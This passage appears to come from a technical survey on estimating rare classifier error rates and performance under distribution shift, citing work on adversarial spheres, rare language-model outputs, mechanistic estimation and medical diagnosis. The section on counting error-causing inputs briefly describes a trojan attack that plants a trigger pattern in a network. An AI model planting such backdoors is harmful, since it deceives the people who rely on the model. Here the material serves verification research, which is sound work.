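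where p(x) is the true density. Let x be the distance from the class mean towards the boundary, so that errors occur beyond x = 4. If g is a Gaussian centred on the boundary, about half the draws are errors. Each has a weight of e^(8 − 4x), which is 0.00034 at the boundary and falls quickly beyond it. With 1,000 draws, the relative standard error is about 7%, a precision that would take ordinary sampling 7 million draws. The same 1,000 draws also give the error rate after the shift, with a relative standard error of about 6%, if the evaluator replaces p(x) with the shifted density.

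The method underestimates the error rate if the draws miss a region where the classifier fails. Suppose the classifier also fails more than four standard deviations from the mean in the opposite direction, which doubles the true rate to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. That region starts eight standard deviations from the centre of g, so 1,000 draws would almost never reach it. The estimate would stay near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an apparent standard error of 7%, and a reader could not tell from the results that half the errors were missing.

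It also fails if the weights vary too much. Suppose each input has 100 more features that don't affect the decision, and g shifts each of them by 0.3 standard deviations. The average squared weight grows by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, and the relative standard error rises to about 670%, which is worse than ordinary sampling. With many features, an evaluator therefore needs a good idea of where the errors are before drawing cases.

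Any error in the specified density carries over to the estimate, because every weight is proportional to p(x). If the true density beyond the boundary is ten times higher than specified, the estimate is ten times too low.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A direct search can find errors when even a very large random test finds none. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also titled *Adversarial Spheres*. Researchers were then trying to explain why image classifiers with few test errors still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a mistake.

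Each input in the study is a list of 500 numbers giving a point on one of two spheres, which share a centre and have radii 1 and 1.3. The two spheres are equally likely, and points are uniformly distributed on each. The label is the sphere the point lies on. Distance from the centre determines the label, so the Bayes error is zero.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate was below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. (The paper's own figure of less than one in 10 million has about 86% confidence.)

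They also searched for errors from random starting points. Each of up to 1,000 steps moved the point in the direction that most increased the network's loss, then put it back on its original sphere, so any error the search found was a possible input with a known label. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a starting point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

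A theorem in the paper explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close to typical points. If a classifier has an error rate of μ on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

whatever the classifier. Errors are furthest from other points when they all lie in a single cap around one pole. But in many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface is close to the equator. Measured along the axis through the pole, a random point's position is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. A cap that holds 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it.

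At an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the limit is 0.23, not much more than the 0.18 that the search found. Doubling the limit on distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were always close to the limit for the observed error rate. They could not include the most accurate networks because those networks made no errors on a million random points.

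One design, the quadratic network, also allows exact calculation. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated version of the input. It makes no errors if all 500 coefficients αᵢ are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, one network made no errors in 20 million random tests, even though most of its coefficients were outside that range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate by treating the sum as Gaussian. Their main text gives a rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but a figure caption that seems to describe the same experiment gives 10⁻¹¹.

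A Gaussian approximation can be badly wrong this far into the tail. If half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.6, the approximation gives an error rate on the inner sphere of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The exact value, from the F distribution, is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶.

The theorem doesn't rule out a perfect classifier for the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a feature that separates them almost perfectly even under attack. It also points out that nearest neighbours fails on the outer sphere, because points there are generally closer to the inner sphere's points than to one another. The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues leave open whether anything similar holds for photographs. A shift that moved inputs by an average of only 0.18 could make nearly all of them errors, so a tiny error rate on one distribution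 doesn't guarantee a low error rate on a nearby one.

### Counting the inputs that cause errors

If the inputs are strings of bits and all strings are equally likely, the error rate is the fraction of strings that cause an error. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) counts these strings for binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose units output one of two values. These networks can be translated into logical formulas, so errors can be counted by counting the ways to make a formula true.

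Exact counting is too slow for large problems, so Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, uses random hashing. It divides the solutions at random into many small groups, counts the solutions in one group by listing them all, and multiplies that count by the number of groups. For example, if there are 16,384 groups and one contains 70 solutions, the estimated total is about 1.15 million. With their settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% confidence, however rare the solutions are.

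NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each, on 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. One experiment used 30 images of handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 black or white pixels. For each image, NPAQ counted how many ways of changing a few pixels caused an error. For a network with 100 hidden units, an average of 561 variants with up to two changed pixels caused errors, or 11.1% of all such variants. With exactly five changed pixels, the average was 16.8 million, or 22.3%.

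Approximate counting was not necessary for these questions. Each image has only 5,051 variants with up to two changes, so a computer could check them all and get an exact count. Even for five changes, there are about 75 million. Ordinary sampling would also work well, since 1,000 random variants would estimate a share of 22.3% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The counting guarantee is most useful when solutions are rare and the input space is too large to list, but nearly all the shares Baluta and colleagues report are above 0.1%.

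Assuming that all inputs are equally likely greatly affects the result. In a trojan attack, someone trains a network to give a chosen label to any image containing a certain pattern. For one network, the attack worked on 77.7% of test digits with the pattern but on only 0.19% of all possible images with it. Most possible images look like random noise, so the second figure almost entirely reflects inputs that nobody would use. Baluta and colleagues note that weighted counting could handle other input distributions, but leave this to future work.

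### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the same problem for small language models. A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and Wu and Hilton always take the highest-scoring token as the output. They estimate how often a random input makes the model output a particular rare token.

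The inputs come from eight specified distributions. Each input is 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token is drawn independently according to a list of frequencies. Some distributions imitate English, Spanish or Python code, while others produce strings of hexadecimal characters or words in capitals. The models have one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

Wu and Hilton can generate the inputs, but they have no formula for the output probabilities. To get reference values, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and selected 256 tokens per distribution with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in this sample, so its reference value has a relative standard error of nearly 50%. At 10⁻⁵, the error is about 0.5%.

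Each estimation method had a budget of 2¹⁶ model runs, or 65,536. Wu and Hilton compared four methods:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* makes tokens more common if they tend to raise the target's score, but still draws each position independently.
- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target score, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.
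- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* splits the model's last internal values into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent. From 2¹⁶ inputs, it gets 2³² artificial combinations.
- *Gaussian Logit Difference* fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then extrapolates into the tail.

Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. The Gaussian method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. It works much like the formula in the opening example, so its poor result is a reason not to assume that the scores of trained networks have Gaussian tails. Of the importance sampling methods, the first was better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because the effects of individual tokens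 don't simply add up in larger models.

The comparison used Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference values of the other tokens. A developer estimating the probability of a dangerous output would not have those values.

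Importance sampling also has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

The specified distributions also differ from real text, in which tokens are not independent. Suppose an output requires three particular tokens in a row, each with a frequency of one in 1,000. If the tokens are independent, the output's probability is 10⁻⁹. If they form a common phrase, in which the second and third tokens each follow the previous one half the time, the probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 250,000 times higher. Errors in the frequencies also multiply, so if each token is twice as common as specified, the output is eight times as likely.

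Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, address the problem of zero estimates. Their loss function stays finite when the estimate is zero, and it has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their estimation method, a form of multilevel splitting, expresses one small probability as a product of larger ones. For instance, a probability of 10⁻⁹ could be split into nine steps, each passed by one case in ten. At each step the algorithm discards the cases furthest from the target output, copies the rest and makes small random changes to the copies.

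The method works on the model's internal values instead of its input tokens, so it needs a distribution for those values. Parulekar and Liu fit one with heavier tails than a Gaussian. They warn that the estimate is biased if this distribution is wrong. A fitted tail that is too light would generally make the estimate too low.

When over- and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they would if a missed danger were much worse than a false alarm, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

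### Calculating from the weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also produced the 2024 study, want to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples of its output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. An evaluator who knows the events are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which ARC says takes roughly 3 million samples.

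Three million samples are too few for a reliable estimate. With a million samples per event, there is a 75% chance that at least one event never occurs, which makes the estimated product zero. Using 300 million samples would give a relative standard error of about 17%, and is still far fewer than 10¹⁸. The saving also depends on the events being independent. If the three events always happen together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

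In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) carry out such a calculation for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, which is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation s equal to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The unit then replaces negative sums with zero, so its average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.40s. If the network has one hidden layer, its exact average output is a weighted sum of these averages.

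With more layers, the totals are only approximately Gaussian, so Wu and colleagues pass an approximate description of the distribution from layer to layer. The description includes means, variances, covariances and, in the more detailed versions, higher-order terms that measure departures from a Gaussian shape.

Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights and 256 units per layer, using 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion) for the reference values. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower, but with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. They also prove that, for a fixed depth, the method eventually outperforms sampling as networks get wider, provided the required error is small enough and the units apply polynomial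 functions.

The rare-event calculation estimated how often a value in the last layer exceeds 3. It took about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 samples. At a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would have a relative error of about 1,000%, which is worse than always guessing zero. The calculation remained better than every alternative tested until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

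These networks were untrained, and a value above 3 is not a misclassification. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, extending it to trained networks, will be much harder. Training gives the weights structure, which can make the terms the method neglects large. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be why their method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training when they used it to train a small network.

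The Gaussian input distribution also matters. The networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the value in the last layer. Suppose that value is roughly Gaussian around zero and exceeds the threshold with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If 1% of inputs were twice as large as specified, the probability would be about eight times as high.

### When the tail is a guess

For real inputs, the distribution has to be estimated from data. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes assuming a family of distributions, estimating its parameters from samples and then calculating the network's behaviour. The researcher says ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

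In the opening example, this approach would be far more precise than counting errors. If the shape and standard deviation are known, 1,000 cases give the mean to within about 0.03 and the error rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of about 13%. If the standard deviation also has to be estimated, the relative standard error rises to about 40%, compared with 560% from counting errors. Rare error rates are very sensitive to the parameters. A standard deviation 10% higher than specified would raise this error rate more than fourfold, but would lower a recall of 84.1% only to 81.8%.

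The shape of the distribution can matter even more. The table compares a Gaussian to a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same mean and standard deviation.

| | Gaussian | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| Cases within two standard deviations of the mean | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| Error rate before the shift | 0.0032% | 0.18% |
| Error rate after the shift | 0.135% | 0.59% |
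| Increase due to the shift | 43-fold | 3.3-fold |

The two distributions look almost the same near the centre, but the t distribution has an error rate 56 times higher before the shift, and the shift increases it by a much smaller factor. An evaluator who wrongly assumes a Gaussian would underestimate the error rates before and after the shift and greatly overestimate the shift's relative effect. More data would not correct this, because it would only make the parameter estimates for the wrong distribution more precise.

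A test set too small to measure an error rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ can still show that a calculated rate is far too low. If the t distribution is correct, 1,000 cases from before the shift have an 83% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% if the Gaussian is correct.

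## Medical and customer data: when only part of the shift is known

A hospital usually sees its new patients' records well before it learns who had the disease. Until then, it can estimate the new distribution of inputs, Q(x), but not the joint distribution of inputs and labels, Q(x, y). Even perfect knowledge of Q(x) may not be enough to determine a classifier's accuracy, as the Gaussian example with an unreliable feature showed.

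### One input distribution, two accuracies

In the four-cell table, x = 1 in half of all cases and the classifier y = x is 80% accurate. Suppose x = 1 now occurs in 70% of cases and the evaluator knows nothing else about the shift.

Under covariate shift, the classifier is still right 90% of the time at x = 1 and 70% of the time at x = 0. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84%.

Under label shift, x = 1 still occurs in 75% of cases with label 1 and 12.5% of cases with label 0. If q is the new share of cases with label 1, then 0.75q + 0.125(1 − q) = 0.70, so q = 0.92. Recall stays at 75% for label 1 and 87.5% for label 0, and accuracy is 0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.875 = 76%.

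| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with x = 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Cases with label 1 | 60% | 72% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| Miss rate for label 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Accuracy when x = 1 | 90% | 90% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy of "always predict 1" | 60% | 72% | 92% |

Both calculations are exact and use all of P and Q(x), but accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. The appropriate response also differs, because y = x is still the best classifier under covariate shift, while "always predict 1" is 16 points more accurate under label shift.

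### Why no method can choose between them

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. An evaluator who knows P and Q(x) can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible posterior, Q(y|x).

One direction is easy, because Q(x) and a single posterior together give the full distribution Q. For the other, suppose there are two classes and two possible posteriors. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first posterior gives label 1 a higher probability than the second does, and predicts 1 wherever the first gives it a lower probability. At each of these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under the first posterior. Its accuracy therefore differs between the two, but P and Q(x)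 are the same, so any method using only P and Q(x) must give the same accuracy estimate for both.

In the four-cell problem, label 1 is more likely under label shift than under covariate shift at both inputs (98.6% versus 90% at x = 1, and 76.7% versus 30% at x = 0). The constructed classifier therefore always predicts 0, and its accuracy is 28% under covariate shift and 8% under label shift.

The theorem allows for classifiers whose accuracy is unambiguous. In their example with two Gaussian classes, Garg and colleagues claim that every classifier has different error rates under covariate shift and label shift, but their proof has a sign error in one term. The earlier one-feature problem, with class means of +1 and −1, is a counterexample. If the inputs change to the mix that 10% positives would produce, the classifier with threshold 0 is 84.1% accurate under either kind of shift. The theorem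 still holds, because a rule that labels everything negative is 90% accurate under label shift and 72% under covariate shift.

The same paper proposes a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses labelled cases from the training distribution to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of cases above the threshold equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the new data. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But it gives only one estimate for any set of inputs, so it can't be right for both shifts in the table, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

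Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. For example, label shift alone could never raise the share of cases with x = 1 above 75%, so a share of 80% would rule it out. Covariate shift is compatible with any new mix of the inputs that occur in training. When unlabelled data can't settle the choice, it depends on knowing how the data arise, and researchers can disagree about that. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) discusses a method by Chen and Su for classifiers trained on balanced classes and then used where a few classes dominate. Chen and Su call this change covariate shift, but Moreo thinks label shift describes it better.

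### Lost customers or lost records

A similar ambiguity arises when a company's data pipeline breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which music streaming subscribers will fail to renew (churn), partly from their recent listening activity.

Recorded activity may fall because subscribers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a join (the database step that matches subscribers to their listening events) failed and filled some activity counts with zeros, in which case the affected subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

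Suppose 20% of subscribers have no recorded activity and 60% of these leave, compared with 10% of the rest. A classifier that predicts churn whenever recorded activity is zero is 84% accurate. The share with no recorded activity then rises to 60%. If behaviour has changed but the churn rate at each activity level has not, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 72%. If the join that adds activity data to subscriber records has instead failed for half of the active subscribers, only 27% of those with recorded zeros leave, and accuracy falls to 52%. Repairing the join would restore accuracy to 84%, but no such repair is available if behaviour has changed.

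Two standard methods for estimating performance without new labels each assume one of these causes. Importance weighting, used earlier for rare errors, here weights old labelled cases by Q(x)/P(x), which assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport keeps the old labels and matches old records to new ones so that the features change as little as possible overall. This suits a recording fault that doesn't change the true outcomes.

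Leest and colleagues tested both methods on public churn data. They simulated a change in behaviour by including more low-activity subscribers, and they simulated a failed join by setting activity to zero in a random half of records. The table shows the average error over 30 draws in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Actual change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
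|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true. When the assumption was false, or when both changes happened together, the method did worse than assuming that performance had not changed.

### Reproducing the fault on labelled data

Leest and colleagues propose a counterfactual test that reproduces both changes on old labelled data. For a failed join, the test blanks out the same share of old records and fills them in as the live system does. It then reweights the old cases to match the current population, runs the model and scores the predictions against the known labels. Repeating the test without the fault estimates how much a repair would help.

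The test needs information that the features alone don't contain:

- a record of what went wrong, such as a flag on each failed join, the date of the last data update or the raw data behind a feature;
- some variables that the fault did not affect, to measure how the population has changed;
- an assumption that, among customers who are alike on those variables, the other features and the churn rate have not changed.

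In the churn experiments with missing data, the combined test's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined test was also the most accurate in most comparisons on other data. These conditions were favourable, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and specified which ones were present. When they introduced four faults at once and specified only some of them, the error was larger.

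The third assumption can also fail. In a simulated 12-week deployment, the test missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a real operator would have learned of the drop more than a month late.

### Damage from the shift or a change in difficulty

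As in that Gaussian example, comparing a trained classifier with the best possible one shows how much of a change in accuracy comes from the difficulty of the task. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for medical diagnosis.

In the simulation, a disease changes the level of a biomarker, and a second variable, such as age, affects both the biomarker and the risk of disease. In one scenario, the biomarker averages −1 in healthy younger patients and +1 in sick ones. The direction reverses in older patients, where it averages +3 in healthy patients and −3 in sick ones. The standard deviation is always 1. The shift changes the share of older patients, which is 40% in training, but not the disease rate or the biomarker's distribution within each age group.

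The researchers derived the predictors from exact posteriors but measured accuracy on 65,536 sampled cases, which gives a standard error of at most 0.2 percentage points. They could have calculated accuracy exactly, without sampling, because the biomarker is Gaussian in each of the four groups and the Φ formula gives the probability of each prediction. The table shows the exact values.

| Predictor | 40% older patients (training) | 90% older patients |
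|---|---|---|
| Trained, biomarker only | 78.2% | 79.1% |
| Best for current patients, biomarker only | 78.2% | 92.3% |
| Trained, biomarker and age group | 93.2% | 98.8% |
| Best for current patients, biomarker and age group | 93.2% | 98.8% |

The shift makes the task much easier, but the biomarker-only predictor gains only about a point of accuracy and ends up 13 points below the best accuracy now possible with the biomarker alone. Comparing its accuracy on labelled test sets from each population would show only the gain and suggest that the shift did no harm. Adding the age group removes the 13-point gap, because the probability of disease given both the biomarker and the age group doesn't change.

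(These figures assume that 20% of younger patients and 90% of older ones are sick. The paper lists 80% for the younger group, but this is probably a misprint. At 80%, the trained biomarker-only predictor would always beat guessing the more common label, while the paper reports that it does worse than a random predictor when the share of older patients exceeds 0.8. At 20%, it falls behind such guessing at a share of about 0.84.)

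Adding age doesn't always help. In a second scenario, the biomarker alone was almost as good. In a third, the shift changed the association between the extra variable and the disease but not the overall disease rate. Neither trained predictor was robust there, and Blaas and colleagues warn that including the extra variable can do more harm than leaving it out. A developer therefore needs to know how the variable relates to the disease before deciding whether to use it.

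The researchers also tested the approach on 21,837 real electrocardiograms, raising the share of patients over 74 in the test set from 25% to as much as 90%. Accuracy fell for all four types of heart abnormality, and adding age as an input helped only slightly and inconsistently. Restricting the training data to match the shifted test sets would have left only about 3,500 recordings, too few to train a good comparison model, so they couldn't tell how much of the fall came from harder cases.

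They checked that the rate of each abnormality within each age group was the same before and after the shift. But they had created the shift by selecting patients by age group, which keeps those rates constant apart from chance, so the check doesn't show that the rates would be the same in another hospital.

### A change in laboratory testing

Sometimes an evaluator knows which part of a system may change but not by how much. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. Doctors test sick patients more often, so a test order is evidence of disease. At a hospital with a different testing policy, an order may be stronger or weaker evidence. This is concept shift, even if the patients and the laboratory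 are the same.

Thams and colleagues describe the new policy by adding δ₀ to the log-odds that a healthy patient is tested and δ₁ to the log-odds that a sick patient is tested, leaving the rest of the distribution unchanged. Using log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1. It also makes shifts more comparable, since adding 10 percentage points is a modest change to a probability of 60% but a very large one to a probability of 0.01%.

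A simpler version without age allows exact calculation. Half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Test results are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5 in sick patients and −0.5 in healthy ones. The best model for this distribution predicts "healthy" without a test and "sick" when a result is above −1. It identifies 93.3% of the sick patients who have a test but wrongly labels 69% of the tested healthy patients as sick. If r₀ and r₁ are the shares of healthy and sick patients tested,

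accuracy = ½ × 0.933r₁ + ½ × (1 − 0.69r₀),

which is 74.8% for the original policy.

Accuracy and average loss are linear in the testing rates, but each rate is an S-shaped function of its δ. The loss therefore isn't concave in the δs, and a search that only moves uphill can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest loss. For example, when δ₀ and δ₁ are equal, accuracy peaks at 75.2% with slightly more testing than before. It falls towards 62% as doctors approach testing everyone, and towards 50% as they approach testing no one. If a search for the worst policy started from a large increase in testing, it would move towards 62% and miss the 50%.

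### Searching for the worst shift

To make the search tractable, Thams and colleagues replace the loss surface with a quadratic approximation around the training distribution:

loss after shift ≈ current loss + δ·g + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the list of shifts, g holds the slopes of the loss at δ = 0 and H its curvatures. Both come from covariances in the training distribution. If one δ applies to all patients, for example, the slope is the average covariance between the loss and the ordering of a test among patients with the same disease status. The search then looks for the largest approximate loss within a chosen distance of δ = 0. The quadratic need not be concave either, but efficient algorithms exist for this particular problem.

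In the simple version, with a common δ between −2 and 2, the approximation correctly identifies −2 as the worst shift for accuracy, but it predicts 55% accuracy there and the exact value is 61%. The approximation is much better for smaller shifts. At δ = −1.05, it predicts 68.3% and the exact value is 68.8%.

Most problems have no such formula to check against. In a larger experiment, Thams and colleagues used a generative model to produce synthetic faces with chosen attributes, such as glasses or baldness. They trained a classifier to predict gender, then searched for the worst distribution by varying 31 parameters that changed how common the attributes were in different groups. To check the result, they generated new faces from the distribution they found and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. They repeated this for 100 validation sets of 1,000 images and compared the quadratic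 method with a search based on importance weighting.

| Search method | Average predicted accuracy | Average simulated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Importance weighting | 82.1% | 88.9% |

Accuracy before the shift was 91.2%. The quadratic method found the more harmful shift in 96% of runs. The search based on importance weighting estimated a larger drop in accuracy, but the shifts it found actually caused a smaller drop, probably because it favoured shifts where noise in the estimate made accuracy look low. Without the simulation, its results would have seemed more useful because they were more alarming.

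### The cost of planning for the worst

Worst-case evaluation is attractive in medicine because labelled data from many hospitals are expensive, and developers can use data they already have to search for the plausible shift that most degrades performance. If the classifier performs acceptably under every plausible shift, the hospital doesn't need to predict which one will happen. Otherwise, the hospital learns of a change to watch for.

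The answer depends heavily on which shifts count as plausible. Thams and colleagues suggest showing the worst case to medical experts, excluding it if they find it unrealistic, and searching again. They do this three times for the simple version of the testing problem and report worst-case accuracies of 16%, 50% and 69%. The formula gives almost the same accuracies, as well as the miss rates.

| Permitted change in policy | Worst case: healthy / sick patients tested | Accuracy | Sick patients missed |
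|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% / 73% | 74.8% | 32% |
| Any | 100% / 0% | 15.4% | 100% |
| δ₀ and δ₁ differ by at most 1 | 0% / 0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| δ₀ = δ₁, at most 20 points less testing overall | 11% / 49% | 68.8% | 55% |

Thams and colleagues call the accuracy in the last worst case comparable to the original accuracy. For a dangerous disease, that case would be much worse than the original, because the model would miss more than half of sick patients instead of about a third.

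Another approach limits the shift by fixing the size of a subgroup. It looks for the worst-performing subgroup that contains a given share of the healthy patients and the same share of the sick ones. The worst-case accuracy is 69% with a share of 80%, and 53% with a share of 50%. With a share of 27% or less it is 15%, because the subgroup can then consist entirely of healthy patients who had a test and sick patients who didn't. A single percentage is harder for a doctor to judge than a testing policy, and even a moderate percentage can permit absurd policies.

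Considering too wide a set of shifts can lead a hospital to reject a useful model. In the simple version, a model that ignores testing is 50% accurate under every policy. If any policy is possible, its worst case is better than the useful model's, 50% against 15%. But it is 25 points less accurate than the useful model under the original policy, and 19 points less accurate in the worst case of the most realistic set.

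A set of shifts that is too narrow gives false reassurance, as Thams and colleagues warn. Their sets hold the distribution of test results fixed. If the hospital reduced testing by 20 points and also switched to a test that doubled the standard deviation of the results, accuracy would fall to 65.4%, below the supposed worst case of 68.8%, and the model would miss 62% of sick patients.

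## From constructed shifts to natural shifts and deployment

A search for the worst change in a hospital's testing policy covers only the kinds of change its designers thought of. Nobody specified many of the changes that classifiers encounter in use, such as new styles of shop front or new ways of taking photographs. Only data can show whether results on constructed shifts predict results on these natural shifts, and much of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

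### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. Each classifier sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifiers are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest, but the method of comparison still applies.

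The researchers call a shift synthetic if someone altered existing images to create it. Their synthetic tests included 38 corruptions (such as noise, blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression), images repainted in another style, and adversarial examples. A natural shift uses unaltered images, and they tested seven of these. One was ImageNetV2, which some of the same researchers had created earlier by repeating the process used to collect the ImageNet test set. Another tested whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames that look alike to people.

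Accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a classifier that does better on ordinary images usually does better on shifted ones too. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, to 78 standard classifiers. It gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a classifier's ordinary accuracy, and they measured how far each classifier exceeds it:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

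If standard classifiers that score 80% on ordinary images usually score 70% on shifted ones, another classifier that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points. Effective robustness can also rise because a classifier gets worse on ordinary images, so the researchers separately report how much an intervention changes accuracy on shifted images. On one set of video frames, for example, networks trained adversarially, on images altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

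Robustness to synthetic shifts only weakly predicted robustness on new photographs. Among the non-standard classifiers, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions (about 6% of the variation) and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on far more data helped slightly in several cases. In the best case it narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

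Sampling error probably weakens the correlation a little. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of almost half a point, while the gains from extra data were at most about 2 points. Some of this error cancels because every classifier was tested on the same images. If the remaining noise made up half the variation in measured robustness on ImageNetV2, the correlation without it would be about 0.34, which is still weak.

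Averaging over many corruptions can also hide which ones predict performance on new datasets. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened or blurred images predicted this performance better than most synthetic tests did. Yet training on such images gave classifiers no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. A synthetic test can therefore be useful for comparing existing classifiers but a poor target for training.

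### Natural shifts that altered training images help with

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the broader conclusion that methods developed on synthetic shifts don't help with natural ones. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They tested several ways of training a standard network, ResNet-50, as well as a larger version of it.

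| Network | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
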